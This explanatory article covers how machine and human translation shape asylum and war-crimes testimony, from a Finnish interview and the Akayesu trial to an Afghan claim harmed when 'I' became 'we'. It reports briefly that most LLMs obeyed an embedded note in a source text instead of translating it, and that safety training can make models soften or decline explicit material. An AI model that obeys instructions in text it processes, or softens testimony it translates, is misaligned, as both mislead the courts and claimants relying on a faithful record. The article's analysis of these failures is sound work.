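# Machine translation of testimony in asylum, war crimes and human rights documentation

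## How testimony becomes a translated record

Machine translation of testimony uses software to translate a person's account of persecution or violence into a language that officials, judges or investigators can read. The accounts come from asylum seekers, who have to show why they cannot safely go home, and from victims and witnesses of war crimes and other abuses. Many of them have little evidence beyond what they say. Asylum cases in particular often depend on a credibility finding, the decision-maker's conclusion on whether to believe the account. The decision-maker reaches it largely by comparing one set of words with another, and those words were usually chosen by someone else, in a language the speaker does not know.

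For decades, human interpreters and translators put testimony into other languages, and they often still do. An interpreter works with live speech and can ask the speaker what she meant. A translator works with text and has time to look things up, but the author is rarely there to answer questions. Software now does both jobs, though for spoken testimony it first has to turn the speech into text, which adds errors of its own. *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (2026) describes a range from raw machine output, through light and full post-editing (correction by a human who reads both languages), to fully human translation.

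### From speech to decision

Almost nobody involved in a real case can compare what an applicant said with what the file contains. Määttä, Puumala and Ylikomi (2020) could do so in *Linguistic, psychological and epistemic vulnerability in asylum procedures* because they had filmed three asylum interviews in Finland and obtained the written records and decisions. One applicant was a Sunni woman from Iraq who spoke Arabic, and the official worked in Finnish through an interpreter.

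The woman described an attack by her husband. Sweeping her arms, she said that a blow came suddenly; he hit her, and she flew against the edge of a wall. The interpreter asked her in Arabic whether her husband had hit her in the face. "He pushed me," she answered. The interpreter repeated that her husband had hit her in the face, and she went on to describe the fall without responding to this. The interpreter gave the official the whole passage in Finnish only after several such exchanges. In his version, the husband struck her straight in the face and her head hit the edge of a door.

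The official, who spent most of this time looking at her screen, typed what she heard. Her record therefore contained the interpreter's words, written in the first person as if they were the applicant's. At the end of the interview, the applicant heard the record read back in oral translation so that she could correct it. The blow to the face and the door both stayed in the record. A second official then wrote the decision from the record and reduced the scene to a phrase about violence and a death threat, which the Immigration Service accepted.

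She won, so the slip did her no harm, but it easily could have. Had she later told a doctor or a judge that her husband pushed her into a wall, a reader comparing that account with the record would have found two contradictions, both introduced by the interpreter. Määttä and colleagues also give the interpreter some credit, since his questions and attention seem to have helped her get through the story at all. Software that translates a written statement offers no such help.

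The Finnish case shows why a translated record is hard to check. The speaker knows what she meant but cannot read the record, and the official who can read it has no way to compare it with what she said. Only someone who knows both languages can do that. The interpreter would be checking his own work, and a second interpreter or bilingual lawyer needs a record of the original words. An audio recording provides one. A transcript in the original language is better still, because the checker can point to the disputed phrase, but an interpreted interview often produces no such transcript.

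Countries differ in how much of an asylum interview they keep on record. In Britain, the Home Office's *Asylum interviews (accessible)* (2025) tells staff to make an audio recording and a typed transcript, and to send the transcript to the claimant, who can also request the audio. But staff may read the transcript over with the claimant only in exceptional circumstances and must refuse to play the recording back, so a mistake is usually found only if the claimant later gets someone bilingual to listen. American rules have required less. In a decision published by the U.S. Department of Justice, an appeals board noted that the regulations require no verbatim transcript of an asylum interview. In a 1995 decision on the same site, the board found the interview records too sparse to review a finding on an applicant's truthfulness and declined to decide the case. For the "credible fear" interview,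 an early screening, courts look for "hallmarks of reliability", which one ruling on FindLaw lists as typed questions and answers, signs that the applicant understood, questions about past or future harm, and an interpreter.

Letters, police papers and written statements are already text, so they go straight to translation. The Home Office does not insist on an accredited translator for them. Its staff may ask where a translation came from and how the claimant knows it is accurate, which is hard to answer for someone who cannot read English. Officials then summarise the translated material in their notes or in the decision itself. Anyone who reads the working language can check a summary against the transcript, but checking it against the original speech requires knowing both languages.

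The Ninth Circuit (2018), an American federal appeals court, relied on three kinds of evidence to judge whether interpretation was faulty: words that the interpreter demonstrably got wrong, answers that did not fit the questions, and the witness's own complaints of not understanding. The last two arise in conversation, so when software translates a letter, the only way to show an error is to have another person compare the translation with the original.

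### How translation software works

Neural machine translation (NMT) is software trained only to translate, such as Google Translate since 2016. It works roughly like this:

1. The program cuts the source sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers.
2. It adjusts each list in the light of its neighbours, so that "bank" beside "river" ends up with different numbers from "bank" beside "loan".
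3. It produces the translation one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source and the output so far, adds a likely one, and repeats until it reaches an end marker.

Written out, the probability of a whole translation is a product:

P(translation | source) = P(word 1 | source) × P(word 2 | source, word 1) × P(word 3 | source, words 1–2) × …

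Developers train the program on millions of sentences paired with human translations, adjusting its internal numbers slightly to make each human translation more probable.

A large language model (LLM), such as GPT or Gemini, also produces text token by token, but its training is different. Developers train it first on a huge mass of general text, most of which is not translation, and then on following instructions. When a user pastes in a statement and asks for English, the model continues the text with a translation. An LLM can take in a whole document at once, which helps it keep names and pronouns consistent from page to page. But it can also follow instructions contained in the document instead of translating them. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (*Last Translation Benchmark*, 2026) tested a text for translation into French that contained a bracketed note saying the target language should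 be Japanese. Most LLMs switched to Japanese, while Google Translate translated the note.

Specialists now add further steps to basic machine translation. For a translation competition, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, used LLMs to write and refine a pool of candidate translations for each segment. LLM judges then compared every pair of candidates, and the one with the most votes won.

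Both kinds of software can be fluent and wrong, for the same reason. Every English sentence in the training data helps the program produce better English, but far fewer sentences help it learn what a particular dialect word or village name means. When the source provides only a weak signal, the program relies on patterns in the target language, and the result reads as smoothly as the rest. In extreme cases the output has no basis in the source, which is called a hallucination. In an example from Zouhar and colleagues, a system translating "What's your name?" from Sandawe, a language of Tanzania, into Arabic returned "Have you seen the rabbit?" A human interpreter who doesn't understand will usually hesitate or ask, but the software's output gives the reader no comparable warning.

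### The errors, on one sentence

This example uses invented testimony whose correct English translation is "Sergeant Daoud shot my brother next to the bridge on 3 May." Every output below is also invented.

| Error | Output | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Sergeant Daoud shot my brother on 3 May. | Removes the place, and a way to test the story |
| Addition | Sergeant Daoud shot my brother twice next to the bridge on 3 May. | Creates a detail the witness will fail to repeat |
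| Substitution | Sergeant Daoud shot my cousin next to the bridge on 3 May. | Changes the victim |
| Wrong person | Sergeant Daoud shot his brother next to the bridge on 3 May. | Cuts the witness's tie to the victim |
| Wrong tense | Sergeant Daoud will shoot my brother next to the bridge on 3 May. | Turns a shooting into a threat |
| Wrong name | Sergeant Davoodi shot my brother next to the bridge on 3 May. | Accuses another man |
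| Wrong date | Sergeant Daoud shot my brother next to the bridge on 5 March. | Clashes with a hospital record |
| Softened wording | Sergeant Daoud hurt my brother next to the bridge on 3 May. | Shrinks the crime |

Omissions and additions are failures of completeness. The rest are failures of accuracy, and every one of these outputs is good English.

The Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) reports in *Hy-MT3* that its previous translation model made such mistakes. It translated the Chinese personal name Xia Yuyu as "the summer rains" and turned people who were touched into people "moved to tears". Safety training can also lead a model to soften what it translates. To translate Swiss criminal-case extracts into several languages for *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), researchers chose a model with comparatively weak safeguards because it would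 not refuse explicit material or tone it down.

How serious a translation error is depends on who reads the text. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) uses a common scoring scheme that deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, with 80 out of 100 as the usual pass mark. A translation whose only fault is a wrong date might lose 5 points and pass comfortably, but in an asylum file that error may be the reason the claim fails.

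### BLEU, chrF and the single statement

Research on translation software relies heavily on automatic scores. Two common ones, BLEU and chrF, compare an output with a reference, which is a translation written by a human. BLEU calculates the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. The score is the fourth root of the product of these four shares, reduced if the output is too short. chrF compares runs of one to six characters, so it penalizes a slightly different word ending less than BLEU does, and it also measures how much of the reference the output covers. People usually report both scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

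Here are two outputs for the invented sentence, scored in lower case and without the full stop.

| | Output A: "Sergeant Daoud shot my brother right by the bridge on 3 May" | Output B: "My brother shot Sergeant Daoud next to the bridge on 3 May" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words that match | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Two-word runs | 8 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Three-word runs | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Four-word runs | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
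| BLEU | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| chrF | 80.7 | 83.1 |

Output A is correct and differs from the reference only in saying "right by" instead of "next to". Output B makes the dead man the killer. BLEU gives them the same score and chrF scores B higher, because B uses exactly the reference's words, but in the wrong order. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, suggest as a rule of thumb that a translation scoring above 50 on a metric closely related to BLEU is good enough for most general purposes. Both outputs would exceed that threshold.

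Researchers mostly use these scores to rank systems over thousands of sentences, where the oddities partly cancel out. *Hy-MT3* reproduces results from the 2026 competition, in which chrF agreed with human judges on the ranking of whole systems almost as well as the best LLM-based scorers did (0.89 against 0.92, where 1 is perfect). On single segments, chrF fell well behind (0.60 against 0.74, using a different measure of agreement).

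Even with better scoring, an average can hide bad translations. The newest Tencent model averaged 91.3 out of 100 on 5,000 samples of real-world text. The LLM judges that produced this score marked a mistranslation in 31.8% of the samples and an omission or addition in 5.5%, and gave 2.2% a score below 60. Many of those faults will be trivial, but a tribunal that receives one letter cannot tell from the average whether that letter is among the 2.2%. Errors are also more common around rare names, dialect words and unusual events, all of which are common in testimony.

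LLM judges also miss some translation errors. Zouhar and colleagues had Qwen 3.7 Plus grade translations of deliberately difficult passages, and it gave GPT-5.6 Sol 89.7 and the human translators 81.8. When the same judge received a written rule for each passage stating what a correct translation must get right, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 31.9% of the passages and the humans on 99.8%. The human pass rate is high partly because the same people wrote the rules and the translations, but that does not explain away GPT-5.6 Sol's low pass rate.

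Human checkers judge meaning more consistently than that, but their numerical scores vary more. When ten annotators with degrees or training in English scored the same translations for *Hy-MT3*, their scores for a single translation typically spread by about 16 points. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that agreement between people suffers most when they have to mark individual errors and when they work in low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on and which many asylum seekers speak.

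### Why testimony is harder than news

Testimony is mostly speech, in whatever dialect the speaker grew up with, while news is edited text in standard language with well-known names. Skorobogat and colleagues translated English passages through four other languages in a row and back into English, and informal passages did worst. On average across the models, 31% of informal passages reached the pass mark, compared with 62% of passages that tested literal meaning. Because a chain of translations magnifies errors, the gap between these percentages is more informative than the percentages themselves.

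Trauma makes the original testimony hard to follow. Määttä and colleagues point out that people often store violent events as fragments and sensations, which do not come out as an orderly story. The speaker jumps between times, drops the subject of a sentence, or finishes a sentence with a gesture, like the Iraqi woman's sweep of the arms. A model that turns this into tidy prose has to infer the missing subject and the tense.

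Euphemism also makes testimony hard to translate. A survivor of rape may say only that a man "shamed" her, and a mother may say that soldiers "took" her son when she means that they killed him. A literal translation can fail to convey the crime, but an explicit one attributes words to the witness that she didn't use, and a court may want to know exactly what she said.

Even names, dates and ranks can be hard to translate. A name from another script has several defensible spellings, so Daoud, Dawood and Davud may be one man or three. Some witnesses count years in a non-Gregorian calendar, and a militia's rank may have no counterpart in a regular army. Languages also differ in how they categorize relatives and parts of the body, and Zouhar and colleagues show how this can cause errors in machine translation. Koreans politely call an elderly stranger "grandmother", and most of the models had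 a shopkeeper address a customer as "Grandma", as though they might be related. Two translators can also correctly choose different words for the same thing, which can make an applicant's two statements seem to disagree.

### Translation models in late 2026

WMT, the field's yearly test of machine translation, has recorded quick progress. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) wrote in the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the LLM era had arrived but that translation was "not solved yet". A year later, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) used the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* to call for an end to evaluation on easy test sets. For its latest round, WMT (2026) planned to have human judges evaluate all submitted systems, except perhaps obviously bad outliers, and to no longer use automatic scores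 to weed out the weaker ones.

The remaining gaps on standard tests are now small. *Hy-MT3*, from November 2026, includes a comparison on 64 lower-resource languages paired with English. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95 out of 100, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored about 94. The much smaller Tencent model scored 93, up from its predecessor's 68. Microsoft Translator, the kind of conventional service a lawyer or caseworker might have available, scored 79. A DeepSeek model scored highest, at 97, but it was also one of the two judges. The test sentences are clean written prose, and Skorobogat and colleagues warn that models may have been trained on such material.

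Zouhar and colleagues collected examples designed to make machine translation fail. More than 300 contributors wrote 3,456 examples in 109 languages, each of which had to be fair to a human translator but too hard for at least eight of ten systems. On a selection of 911, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed about 42%, and Google Translate passed under 2%. The systems predate the newest releases, and because the examples were chosen to be hard, the results don't measure how often systems mistranslate ordinary text. The most useful result for testimony is that the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90% when the researchers showed the models the rules beforehand. The models could mostly translate correctly once someone had pointed out the difficulty, but when they had to write such rules themselves, they passed only 13%.

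An asylum seeker who relies on a phone to translate has nobody to point out where the translation may go wrong, and the lawyer may not suspect a problem. *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* cites research in which legal professionals often underestimated the limits of machine translation. In one survey it cites, Polish practitioners had high trust in general-purpose tools and showed little awareness of the risks. Many legal systems still require certified human translations for certain documents because, according to the paper, a certified translator takes responsibility for the text.

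## The standard set for human interpreters, and the Kinyarwanda testimony in Akayesu

Rules that require a human translator are based on the assumption that a competent person can put testimony into another language accurately and will take responsibility for the result. The trial of Jean-Paul Akayesu is a good test of that assumption because the judges explained in writing how they handled the interpretation. Akayesu was mayor of Taba, a municipality in central Rwanda, during the 1994 genocide of the country's Tutsi minority. On 2 September 1998 the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), a United Nations court in Arusha, Tanzania, convicted him of genocide. Most of the witnesses spoke Kinyarwanda, but the court worked in English and French, and none of its judges was Rwandan.

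### From Kinyarwanda to French to English

For most of the testimony, one interpreter translated the Kinyarwanda into French and another translated the French into English, so any mistake in the French carried over into the English. In the ICTR's *Akayesu Judgment*, the judges admitted "obvious risks of misunderstandings" in the English version. They relied on the French transcript where the two differed, and sometimes printed the Kinyarwanda when a finding depended on particular words. They also noted that the same difficulties had affected investigators' pre-trial interviews. The defence based much of its questioning on differences between those early statements and what witnesses said in court.

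*Sociolinguistic Challenges of Prosecuting Rape as Genocide at the International Criminal Tribunal*, a study of the courtroom exchanges, shows how little of the interpretation anyone could check. In 1996 Michael Karnavas, then one of Akayesu's lawyers, asked how the judges could know that a statement was accurate if he presented it in English and asked a Kinyarwanda speaker to confirm it. Recordings don't help much because they mostly carry the interpreters' voices, and the tribunal distorted and often cut the speech of the women who testified about rape, to protect them. Akayesu understood both Kinyarwanda and French, and the prosecutor suggested at the start of the trial that he could point out any mistakes.

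### The words that decided the case

The original indictment did not include rape. In January 1997 a witness mentioned, while describing something else, that three men had raped her six-year-old daughter. The tribunal's investigators had not asked her about it. After another witness described rapes at the municipal office, the prosecution added new charges and five more women testified. The interpreters translated four different Kinyarwanda expressions as "rape", and the judges had to decide whether those translations were correct and settle the meaning of four political terms.

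| Word or expression | Basic meaning | Further meaning in the testimony or in 1990s Rwanda |
|---|---|---|
| gusambanya | To bring someone to commit adultery or fornication | To rape |
| kurongora | To have sex with a woman, whether or not she consents | To rape |
| kuryamana | To share a bed, or to have sex | To rape |
| gufata ku ngufu | To take anything by force | To rape |
| Inkotanyi | A king's warriors in the 19th century; later the army of the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel movement | RPF supporters, and sometimes Tutsi in general |
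| Inyenzi | Cockroach | Tutsi insurgents of the 1960s, then the RPF; an insult |
| Ibyitso | Accomplices | Tutsi in general |
| Interahamwe | People who attack or work together | The ruling party's youth movement and others who joined in with it; depending on context, people who kill together |

The judges reviewed the expressions for rape in the transcript with the tribunal's official interpreters. They also consulted a dictionary, which translates *kurongora* as "raped" in an example sentence about three young men who rob a woman. A verb that does not indicate whether there was consent can therefore mean rape when the rest of the sentence makes this clear, and a translator who looks only at the verb will miss that meaning.

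One interpreter can be heard struggling with this verb. Witness OO was quoting men who told Akayesu that they were taking some girls away. The interpreter began the sentence in French, stopped twice before the verb, and asked the witness in Kinyarwanda whether she had said *kubarongora*. The witness confirmed it, and the interpreter chose *coucher*, to sleep or have sex with someone. The English transcript has "to sleep with" and "to make love to", which is far too gentle a phrase for what the men were threatening. But the interpreter had at least recognized the difficulty and checked the word with the witness, the only person who could help.

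The dispute over Witness JJ was more serious. She described militiamen taking girls and women into a forest, and the interpreter said in French that the men began to rape them. Akayesu objected that the interpreter had introduced the idea of rape, when JJ had said that the men did what they wanted with them. *Sociolinguistic Challenges* assumes that JJ used this common euphemism and defends the interpreter for conveying what she meant.

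The sentence that the ICTR judges printed in Kinyarwanda includes *babafata ku ngufu*, a form of the expression for taking someone by force. The words that follow seem to be the ones Akayesu was quoting. If so, he was right that the French translation was loose, but he left out the phrase that best supported it. The judges concluded that the interpreters had translated the Kinyarwanda expressions accurately. They relied partly on the tribunal's own interpreters to vouch for its interpreting, which was a weakness, but printing the sentence let any Kinyarwanda speaker check their conclusion. Akayesu later raised interpretation as one of his grounds of appeal.

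For the political terms, the judges relied heavily on an expert witness, the Rwandan linguist Mathias Ruzindana. He had studied newspapers and tapes of the extremist radio station RTLM, and he also drew on his own experience of the war. He told the court that the meaning of such words depends on when and where someone uses them. *Ibyitso*, for example, had long meant accomplices, but from about 1991 people also used it for all Tutsi. Many witnesses would not say that *Inyenzi* meant cockroach, although the judges came to see that any Rwandan would know it did. Ruzindana explained that Rwandans often answer delicate questions indirectly, and the judges decided not to disbelieve witnesses merely for doing so.

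These meanings mattered to the legal question of whether Akayesu had incited others to commit genocide, as well as to the facts. The judges held that incitement could be direct even if it was implicit, and asked whether the people he was addressing immediately understood what he meant. A translation that gave only the dictionary sense of his words could therefore have hidden the incitement. Translation software could now use a glossary based on Ruzindana's findings, but the court would still need a person to explain and defend the entries, particularly when the defence preferred a narrower meaning.

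### Interpreter codes and what software can do

Not every code would allow an interpreter to turn "did what they wanted" into "raped". The federal standards on the website of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida require court interpreters to preserve the speaker's level of language, without omissions, additions or explanations. Under this rule the interpreter must keep a euphemism, and a lawyer has to ask what the witness meant. *Translation and Interpretation*, from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), adds that interpreters must alert the judges to any doubt arising from the speaker's choice of words. This seems the best arrangement for testimony, because the record keeps the witness's own expression and the judges learn that it may mean more than it appears to.

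The European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA) expects much the same in an asylum interview. Its *Ten Essential Rules for Interpretation in the Asylum Procedure* tells interpreters not to leave out, add or change anything, and to flag any obstacle to understanding. Software can translate a particular statement accurately and completely, and often does so with ordinary written text. It can also keep the register, at least if the user asks for a close translation and the model doesn't soften the language. But whoever relies on the output has to arrange for someone to check it, and should be held responsible if nobody does.

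Most of the ICTR's interpreters were Tutsi, and defence lawyers often attacked their impartiality on that ground. Translation software has no ethnic or family ties to either side of a war, but its training text may still favour one side's vocabulary. An institution that deploys it has to test for that bias, and would have to explain a biased translation to the court.

The ICTY required its interpreters to maintain confidentiality even after they left, and to respect legal privilege in conversations between lawyer and client. With machine translation, confidentiality depends on where the software runs. A model on the tribunal's own computers need not send testimony anywhere, but a public website may keep what a user pastes into it, and the lawyer or official who chose it is responsible for the disclosure.

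Software does worst on the duties that depend on knowing one's limits. The code of AUSIT (2024), the Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators, requires members to decline work beyond their competence, and many Australian agencies hold non-members to the code too. The South Dakota Unified Judicial System's *Interpreter code of ethics* requires interpreters to tell the court at once if they doubt they can fully carry out an assignment. A conventional translation program usually produces a translation whatever it receives. An LLM can express doubt, but the models Zouhar and colleagues tested were poor at identifying where a passage was difficult. The institution therefore has to test the software in each language beforehand and block the languages in which it is too weak.

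A human interpreter who realises that she mistranslated a word earlier has to tell the court. The American federal standards expressly require this, and ICTY interpreters quickly acknowledged and corrected mistakes. With machine translation, a second model can find some of the first model's errors if somebody thinks to run it. But when a company improves its model, the old translations stay in the case files. Interpreter codes do not require the company to warn the courts that used them, so someone at the court would have to look for the affected cases.

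### The professions' positions on AI

In 2024 a Czech immigration bill proposed letting officials use a "certified technical device" instead of a registered interpreter. The International Federation of Translators opposed it in its *Position Paper on the Use of AI in Interpreting* (2024). Under the bill, the foreigner could object to an inaccurate translation, but only until the end of the interpreted proceeding. The Federation's best argument was that neither the foreigner nor the official would normally know both languages, so they would have no good way to discover an error in time. It also argued that only a human interpreter can be liable for an error, and that those who supply a device should answer for its failures.

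Statements since then have mostly taken the same position, though they allow some use of AI. EULITA, the European Legal Interpreters and Translators Association, declared on 15 March 2026 that courts and other legal bodies should never use AI translation or interpreting unless a qualified professional who knows both languages checks the result. It accepts AI as an aid to interpreters, for example in preparing for an assignment. It also wants users to know which part of the work AI did and which person is responsible for the outcome, and it recommends a pilot study in the relevant languages before any new system is introduced. According to EULITA, software companies avoid liability or limit it to the licence fee, and it is unclear whether the official who decides to use the software is liable.

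In Australia, NAATI, the body that certifies interpreters and translators, published a statement on AI in March 2025. AUSIT (2025) published a position in November for both practitioners and the people who use their services. In the United States, the American Translators Association's *Think AI should replace interpreters?* cites the National Center for State Courts, which trains judges and court staff and advises against replacing human interpreters with AI for live court speech. According to *A Guide To Help You Talk to Interpreting Clients About AI*, the AI group of the International Association of Conference Interpreters has produced a decision tree that interpreters can use to help clients decide whether automatic speech translation suits their event.

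These associations represent people whose income is at stake, and some of their claims about quality are too broad for late 2026. EULITA, for example, treats humans as always more accurate, which is doubtful for plain written text in major languages. The argument about checking is stronger, because even a very accurate system makes some mistakes. Fantinuoli, who researches interpreting technology at the University of Mainz, expects machines to approach and sometimes surpass human interpreters, but he too thinks there may be good reasons to prefer humans in some settings.

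Machine translation is much easier to check in text than in speech. The International Organization for Standardization's standard for full human post-editing, ISO 18587 (2017), covers the process and the skills of the people who do it. Its general standard for translation services, ISO 17100 (2015), excludes post-edited machine output. ISO 20228 (2019) covers legal interpreting. All three are voluntary and concern how people should work, so a certificate does not prove that a particular statement was translated correctly. No one can post-edit a live interview in the ordinary sense, because the official bases the next question on the last answer. To satisfy EULITA in a live interview, someone who knows both languages would have to follow along and step in, and that person could do the interpreting instead.

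### How often humans fail

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often interpreters mistranslate testimony. The best-known evidence comes from Nancy Combs, an American law professor who read transcripts from the tribunals for Rwanda, Sierra Leone and East Timor. She reported in *Fact finding without facts* (2010) that across all the completed Sierra Leone trials and a handful of Rwandan ones, more than half of the prosecution witnesses seriously contradicted their earlier statements. Some contradictions were about a date or place, but just as many were about the nature of the crime or what the defendant had done.

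This is not an error rate for interpreters, because Combs lists interpretation as one cause alongside limited schooling, cultural differences and lying, and it is seldom clear from the transcripts which was responsible. When witnesses explained themselves, most blamed investigators for asking the wrong questions or interpreters for recording the wrong answers, according to *Cultural competence amidst evidentiary transformations* (Combs, 2026). Some of them were surely right. But in William & Mary Law School's *Combs Explores International Criminal Justice in the Absence of Facts*, she pointed out that frequent interpretation errors also give dishonest witnesses an excuse. Poor interpreting can therefore lead a court to doubt truthful witnesses, or to excuse lies as interpreters' mistakes.

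Some misunderstandings never come to light. Combs mentions an East Timorese witness who seemed evasive about a man who had died. The court learned of a local taboo against talking about the dead only because somebody in the courtroom knew about it. In *Languages and Linguistic Issues before the International Criminal Court*, Péter Kovács, who was a judge at that court, describes a more mundane problem. The people who wrote down victims' accounts in Congo were not always trained to spell the names of people and places they heard, and judges later had to work out whether two similar names belonged to one person.

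British asylum cases have similar problems, though the evidence is thin. In an article for the Refugee Law Initiative in May 2026, Mohammad Shehadeh, a school student, drew on two immigration practitioners, a professional interpreter and a standards body. One practitioner had seen an applicant give the same account at two hearings, with different interpreters, and appear coherent at one and inconsistent at the other. The interpreter admitted that interpreters leave things out and edit under time pressure, making mistakes that would fail them in a professional examination. Shehadeh also writes that asylum interpreters need no accreditation. Four sources can't establish how common these problems are, but his proposal that the record should state who interpreted and with what qualifications would cost very little. The Home Office sets rules for its own freelance interpreters in its *Interpreter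 code of conduct and guidance* (2026), but a judge can't tell from the code alone how well someone interpreted on the day.

The quality of interpreting also depends on working conditions. ICTY interpreters sat in soundproof booths, worked in pairs and swapped every thirty minutes. Courthouse News' *Translating justice* reports that the head of the service managed about 170 language staff. Ordinary courts rarely provide these conditions. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that when a defendant appears by video link from prison, interpreters often talk over the lawyers or fit a few words into the pauses, and that the risk of losing information is high.

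Hiring a human also no longer guarantees human interpreting. *AI and Fraud in the Booth* (rpstranslations, 2026), a blog post by an interpreter, relays colleagues' accounts of two events at which hired interpreters secretly read AI translations aloud from a screen. Other interpreters noticed the long delays and repeated mistakes in names. These accounts are second-hand and concern conferences, but a court or asylum office would have the same problem, because an interpreter who doesn't really understand the speaker can't catch the software's mistakes, and listeners believe that a professional already has.

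### When nobody can interpret

For many languages, the realistic alternative to software is a long wait or an unqualified bilingual speaker. Florencia Russ, who runs a translation company, says in Thomson Reuters' *Navigating language translation* that shortages are worst for less common language pairs and in rural areas. Courts then postpone hearings, and people wait longer for their cases to be resolved. Thomson Reuters sells legal technology and has an interest in this claim, but the problem is real, and courts such as the Orange County Superior Court in California have turned to AI translation to deal with it. The International Federation of Translators calls it "unacceptable" to use machine interpreting as a stop-gap. That position is hard to defend as a universal rule, especially when someone is waiting in detention.

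Languages with few interpreters often also have little data for training translation software, so the software tends to be weakest where courts need it most. Even the newest models need testing on the speech and dialects that come before a court.

Machine translation is clearly better than nothing for finding out what a letter is about or whether a new arrival needs a doctor, since people can usually discover and correct a mistake soon afterwards. But when an official will search an account for contradictions, a bad translation can be worse than a delay, because it may create contradictions that get the claim rejected.

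Qualified Rwandan interpreters were scarce after the genocide, so the ICTR also had fewer than it needed. Its judges trusted the English transcript least and went back to the Kinyarwanda for words that mattered. A tribunal with only a machine translation could do the same, and could refuse to hold a discrepancy against the speaker until a qualified person has checked the translation against the original, but it would have to keep the original.

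## The Afghan affidavit in which "I" became "we"

In 2020 Uma Mirkhail, a translator of Afghan languages, was working with a Pashto-speaking refugee who had sought asylum in the United States. In her first interviews the woman had said that she went through a particular event alone, but her written application seemed to mention other people with her. A judge in an American court had thought the difference large enough to deny her claim. Mirkhail went over the documents and found that an automated translation tool had changed "I" in the woman's statement to "we".

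The journalist Andrew Deck reported the case in Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023), and it has become the stock example of machine translation harming an asylum seeker. His account is four short paragraphs long. He did not name the tool, the court or the event, or print the Pashto statement or the judge's decision, which is normal because asylum files are confidential. The tool was almost certainly conventional translation software, since ChatGPT came out only in November 2022.

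### One report and its retellings

The story changed as others retold it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm caused by AI, based its entry *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* only on Deck's article. A translator whose identity the broadcaster concealed told a very similar story in PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023). Mirkhail's organisation, Respond Crisis Translation, a coalition of more than 2,500 translators who help migrants, gave a version in *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions*. Others appear in *Machine Translation at the Border*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, and in a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

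| Account | Language | Who ran the tool | Who refused the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of World | Pashto | Not stated | A U.S. court |
| AI Incident Database | Pashto | U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), as an allegation | "A US agency" |
| PBS News Hour | Dari | Not stated | A judge |
| Respond Crisis Translation | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| *Machine Translation at the Border* | Not stated | Immigration authorities, by implication | Not stated |
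| Lowy Institute | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Deck's version is the earliest, and it names the person who read the file. He mentioned USCIS only when discussing social media checks, so the database's editors must have inferred the agency's role in this case. They also dated the case to 20 June 2020, although Deck gave only the year. The DeepLearning.AI article gets the reason for the refusal wrong. It says that "we" leads officials to think several people have filed one application, but in Deck's report the refusal was due to a conflict between two accounts. The PBS translator called her example recent and said the language was Dari, so she may have been describing a second case or misremembering the first.

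An immigration judge probably refused the claim, since Deck wrote of a court and a judge, though a USCIS officer may have held the interviews. USCIS is part of the Department of Homeland Security, and its asylum officers interview people who apply on their own initiative. Immigration judges belong to the Department of Justice and decide the claims of people the government is trying to deport, including many referred by USCIS.

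Applicants submit their own written applications, so the tool was probably used by someone on the woman's side, such as a friend, a volunteer or a lawyer's assistant. In another client's case, however, Respond Crisis Translation blames "the government's machine translation errors" for an earlier refusal. That client later won, but the organization does not explain how the government came to translate the person's words.

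Without the original text, outsiders can't tell how the error arose either. If the Dari case is a separate one, the software may have translated the pronoun literally. Dari is the Afghan variety of Persian, and Persian speakers sometimes say "we" about themselves out of modesty. If the speaker did so here, a literal translation would be misleading.

### From a pronoun to a refusal

A wrong pronoun can lead to a refusal as follows:

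1. The applicant gives her account in writing. The form has to be in English, so somebody translates what she wrote, and she signs a text that she can't read.
2. She gives the account again aloud, to an officer who questions her through an interpreter and takes notes in English. If border officials stopped her, this may happen before she fills in the form.
3. An officer, a judge or the government's lawyer compares the two English texts. In one she was alone, and in the other "we" were there.
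4. Someone asks her to explain. All she can truthfully answer is that she was alone and never wrote anything else.
5. The decision-maker considers whether that is a reasonable explanation and whether to believe the rest of her story.

According to Respond Crisis Translation, the machine had changed every "I" in the Afghan woman's statement to "we". That probably made the error harder to notice, because the statement still read as a coherent story about a group. A mix of "I" and "we" might have made a careful reader suspicious.

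USCIS's training module *Credibility* (2016) tells officers who find such a discrepancy to identify the type of problem, decide whether it is relevant to the claim, inform the applicant, let her explain, and then judge whether the explanation is reasonable. It warns that the more detail an applicant gives, the more chances there are for contradictions, even if she is entirely truthful.

Several of the module's examples involve language. A Haitian woman's application stated that she lived with her father, and she said in Creole that she had stayed with relatives after his death. The interpreter translated *paran*, which can mean either relatives or parents, as "parents", and the officer doubted her as a result. A Spanish speaker said she hadn't fled at once because she was *embarazada*, pregnant, but the interpreter said she was too embarrassed to travel. The module also notes that a "brother"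 in one culture may be a "cousin" in another.

One of its examples is especially close to the Afghan case. A man's written application stated that someone had shot at him, but he told the officer that nobody ever had. He explained that his representative had written the statement and that he had signed it without reading it. According to the module, an inconsistency like this is generally not enough on its own to justify disbelieving someone.

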